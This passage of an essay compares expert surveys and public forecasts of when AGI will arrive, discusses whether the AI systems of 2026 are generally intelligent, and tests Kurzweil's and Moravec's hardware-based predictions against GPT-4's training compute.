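Larger surveys of researchers at mainstream machine learning conferences began in 2016, and AI Impacts has collected their results. These respondents are more like the doubters at AI@50 than the enthusiasts at AGI-09, whose median is included for comparison.

| Year | Respondents | Median date for an even chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 at AGI-09 | 2040 | 31 |
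| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 |

The AGI-09 date is for passing the Turing test. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much harder. So in 2023 mainstream researchers expected a harder achievement than the AGI enthusiasts had been asked about, and a shorter wait for it. Bainbridge's experts had put brain-equivalent machines eighty years away.

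I would not rely on any single date in the table, because wording still matters as much as it did at AI@50. In the 2016 survey, respondents put machines that could do every *task* in 2061. Asked when machines could do every *occupation*, which should mean nearly the same thing, they said 2138. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander concludes that many of them had probably never thought about the question in those terms. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an even stranger case. When the institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million.

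Alexander also checked the surveys against 32 specific tasks, such as writing a school history essay. The 2016 group did well, as AI managed six tasks before the group's median date and six after it. The 2022 group answered the same questions and did very badly. AI managed all nine of the tasks he could score earlier than the group had forecast, and eight of them earlier than the respondents had thought at all likely. ChatGPT could do five of them three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Alexander explains the results by suggesting that people tend to give a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, and give much the same number whenever they are asked, which happened to be correct in 2016.

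The same habit would explain much about the forecasts of the mid-2000s, when people used "twenty years" and "fifty years" in a similar way. It should also make us wary of assuming the 2023 median is better informed than the earlier ones just because it is newer.

Several public forecasts put AGI much sooner than the 2023 survey's median of 2047. According to a table in *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, Elon Musk predicts AGI at the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gives it about even odds by 2030, the Metaculus community gives it even odds by 2033, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks it is about a decade away.

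The range of forecasts is still wide, but it has shifted earlier. In 2006, anyone who predicted general intelligence by around 2030 was seen as an enthusiast. Twenty years later, that date is close to the middle of the public forecasts, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates not far from those of the enthusiasts at AGI-09.

### Whether the systems of 2026 are generally intelligent

Whether any of the open forecasts has already come true depends on the two definitions that people confused in 2006.

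If AGI means a system that can learn and reason across many kinds of task, there is a good case that it exists in some form. Brower complained that Deep Blue could only play chess. A single language model can write an essay, translate, write a computer program and answer questions on most subjects, without having been built separately for each. Turing's argument also supports this view. If people cannot tell the machine from a person in conversation, it is hard to justify calling only the person intelligent.

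Jones and Bergen do not go that far. They think their experiment measured humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part. They also point out that models usually failed when told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and succeeded once a researcher had told them what sort of person to be. Bergen suggested, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what appearing human required. That is a gap in reasoning, but it was found in models from 2024 and early 2025. In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona instructions from a description of the game and passed.

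The sceptics have a stronger case if the standard is human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work of a typical adult, because AI's abilities are still very uneven. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten forecasts for the year in areas from mathematics to logistics. One of the easier ones was that an AI without special training would play Pokémon, or a game about as difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old. It gave this about an 80 per cent chance of happening by December, so success was evidently not taken for granted in January. Yet in August its author delegated much of the work of scoring the forecasts to two AI models, and a ten-year-old could not have done that work.

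Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, asked in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026) whether AGI would finally arrive, and proposed a new "Turing-AGI Test" to settle the matter. A new test is sensible, since the old one no longer separates the two sides. But it won't end the argument by itself, because anyone who thinks intelligence must include Hofstadter's depth or More's imagination can accept the result of any practical test and still say that the machine lacks these qualities.

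I think the systems of 2026 are general in the sense that Goertzel and his colleagues used to distinguish their work from narrow AI, and that people still disagree about whether these systems can do a typical adult's whole job. The forecasts for 2029 and later are therefore still open, but the forecast of "centuries" looks much less plausible than it did in 2008.

### Right dates for the wrong reasons

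A forecaster can name the right year by luck, or because two mistakes in the reasoning cancel out. People treat a successful forecast as a reason to trust the next one, so it matters whether the reasoning was sound. Hsu's successful forecast about Go, for example, is no reason to trust brute force on another problem.

The hardware-based forecasts need the same check, since Kurzweil's date of 2029 may well turn out to be right. He argued that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain ($10^{16}$ calculations per second) by about 2020, and that brain scans would supply the software. He concluded that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

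The price forecast failed badly. GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on chips that cost roughly $400 million. If the run lasted three months, or $7.8 \times 10^6$ seconds, then $1,000 worth of chips delivered

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{7.8 \times 10^{6} \times 400{,}000} \approx 6 \times 10^{12}$$

operations per second, less than a thousandth of what Kurzweil expected for 2020. Chips for data centres cost more than chips for home computers, and training never uses their full speed, but a tenfold allowance for both still leaves him more than a hundredfold short. Moravec had asked for only $10^{14}$ at that price by about 2030, and he could still be right.

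GPT-4 arrived anyway because a company spent 400,000 times as much as either man had allowed for. Moravec had doubted that anyone would spend even $20 million on one imitation human, but the owner of a trained network can copy it and sell its work to millions of customers, which makes a huge outlay worthwhile. Moravec himself had the idea of training programs on big computers at the factory, but he never took it into account in his dates.

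The software came from training on text, not from brain scans, and the brain's wiring contributed little beyond the general idea of a neural network.

On Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, GPT-4's training used about as much computing as a human lifetime. A brain that performs $10^{16}$ operations per second would take about 63 years to perform the $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations used in training. This suggests, in the method's defence, that Kurzweil was right to think a learning machine needs computing on a roughly human scale before it does humanlike things. I find this only mildly persuasive, because estimates of the brain ranged over a factor of 100,000, so one of them was likely to fit. On Moravec's figure, the same training run equals more than 6,000 years of brain activity.

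The forecasts' broad claim, that more computing would make AI possible within a few decades, has held up far better than McCarthy's view that computers were already fast enough. But the specific steps from computing power to a date have not held up. Kurzweil's other date, 2045, depends on $1,000 buying $10^{26}$ calculations per second. If prices are already a thousandfold behind his curve and halve every 18 months from here, that shortfall alone delays the date by fifteen years, even if he wins his bet.
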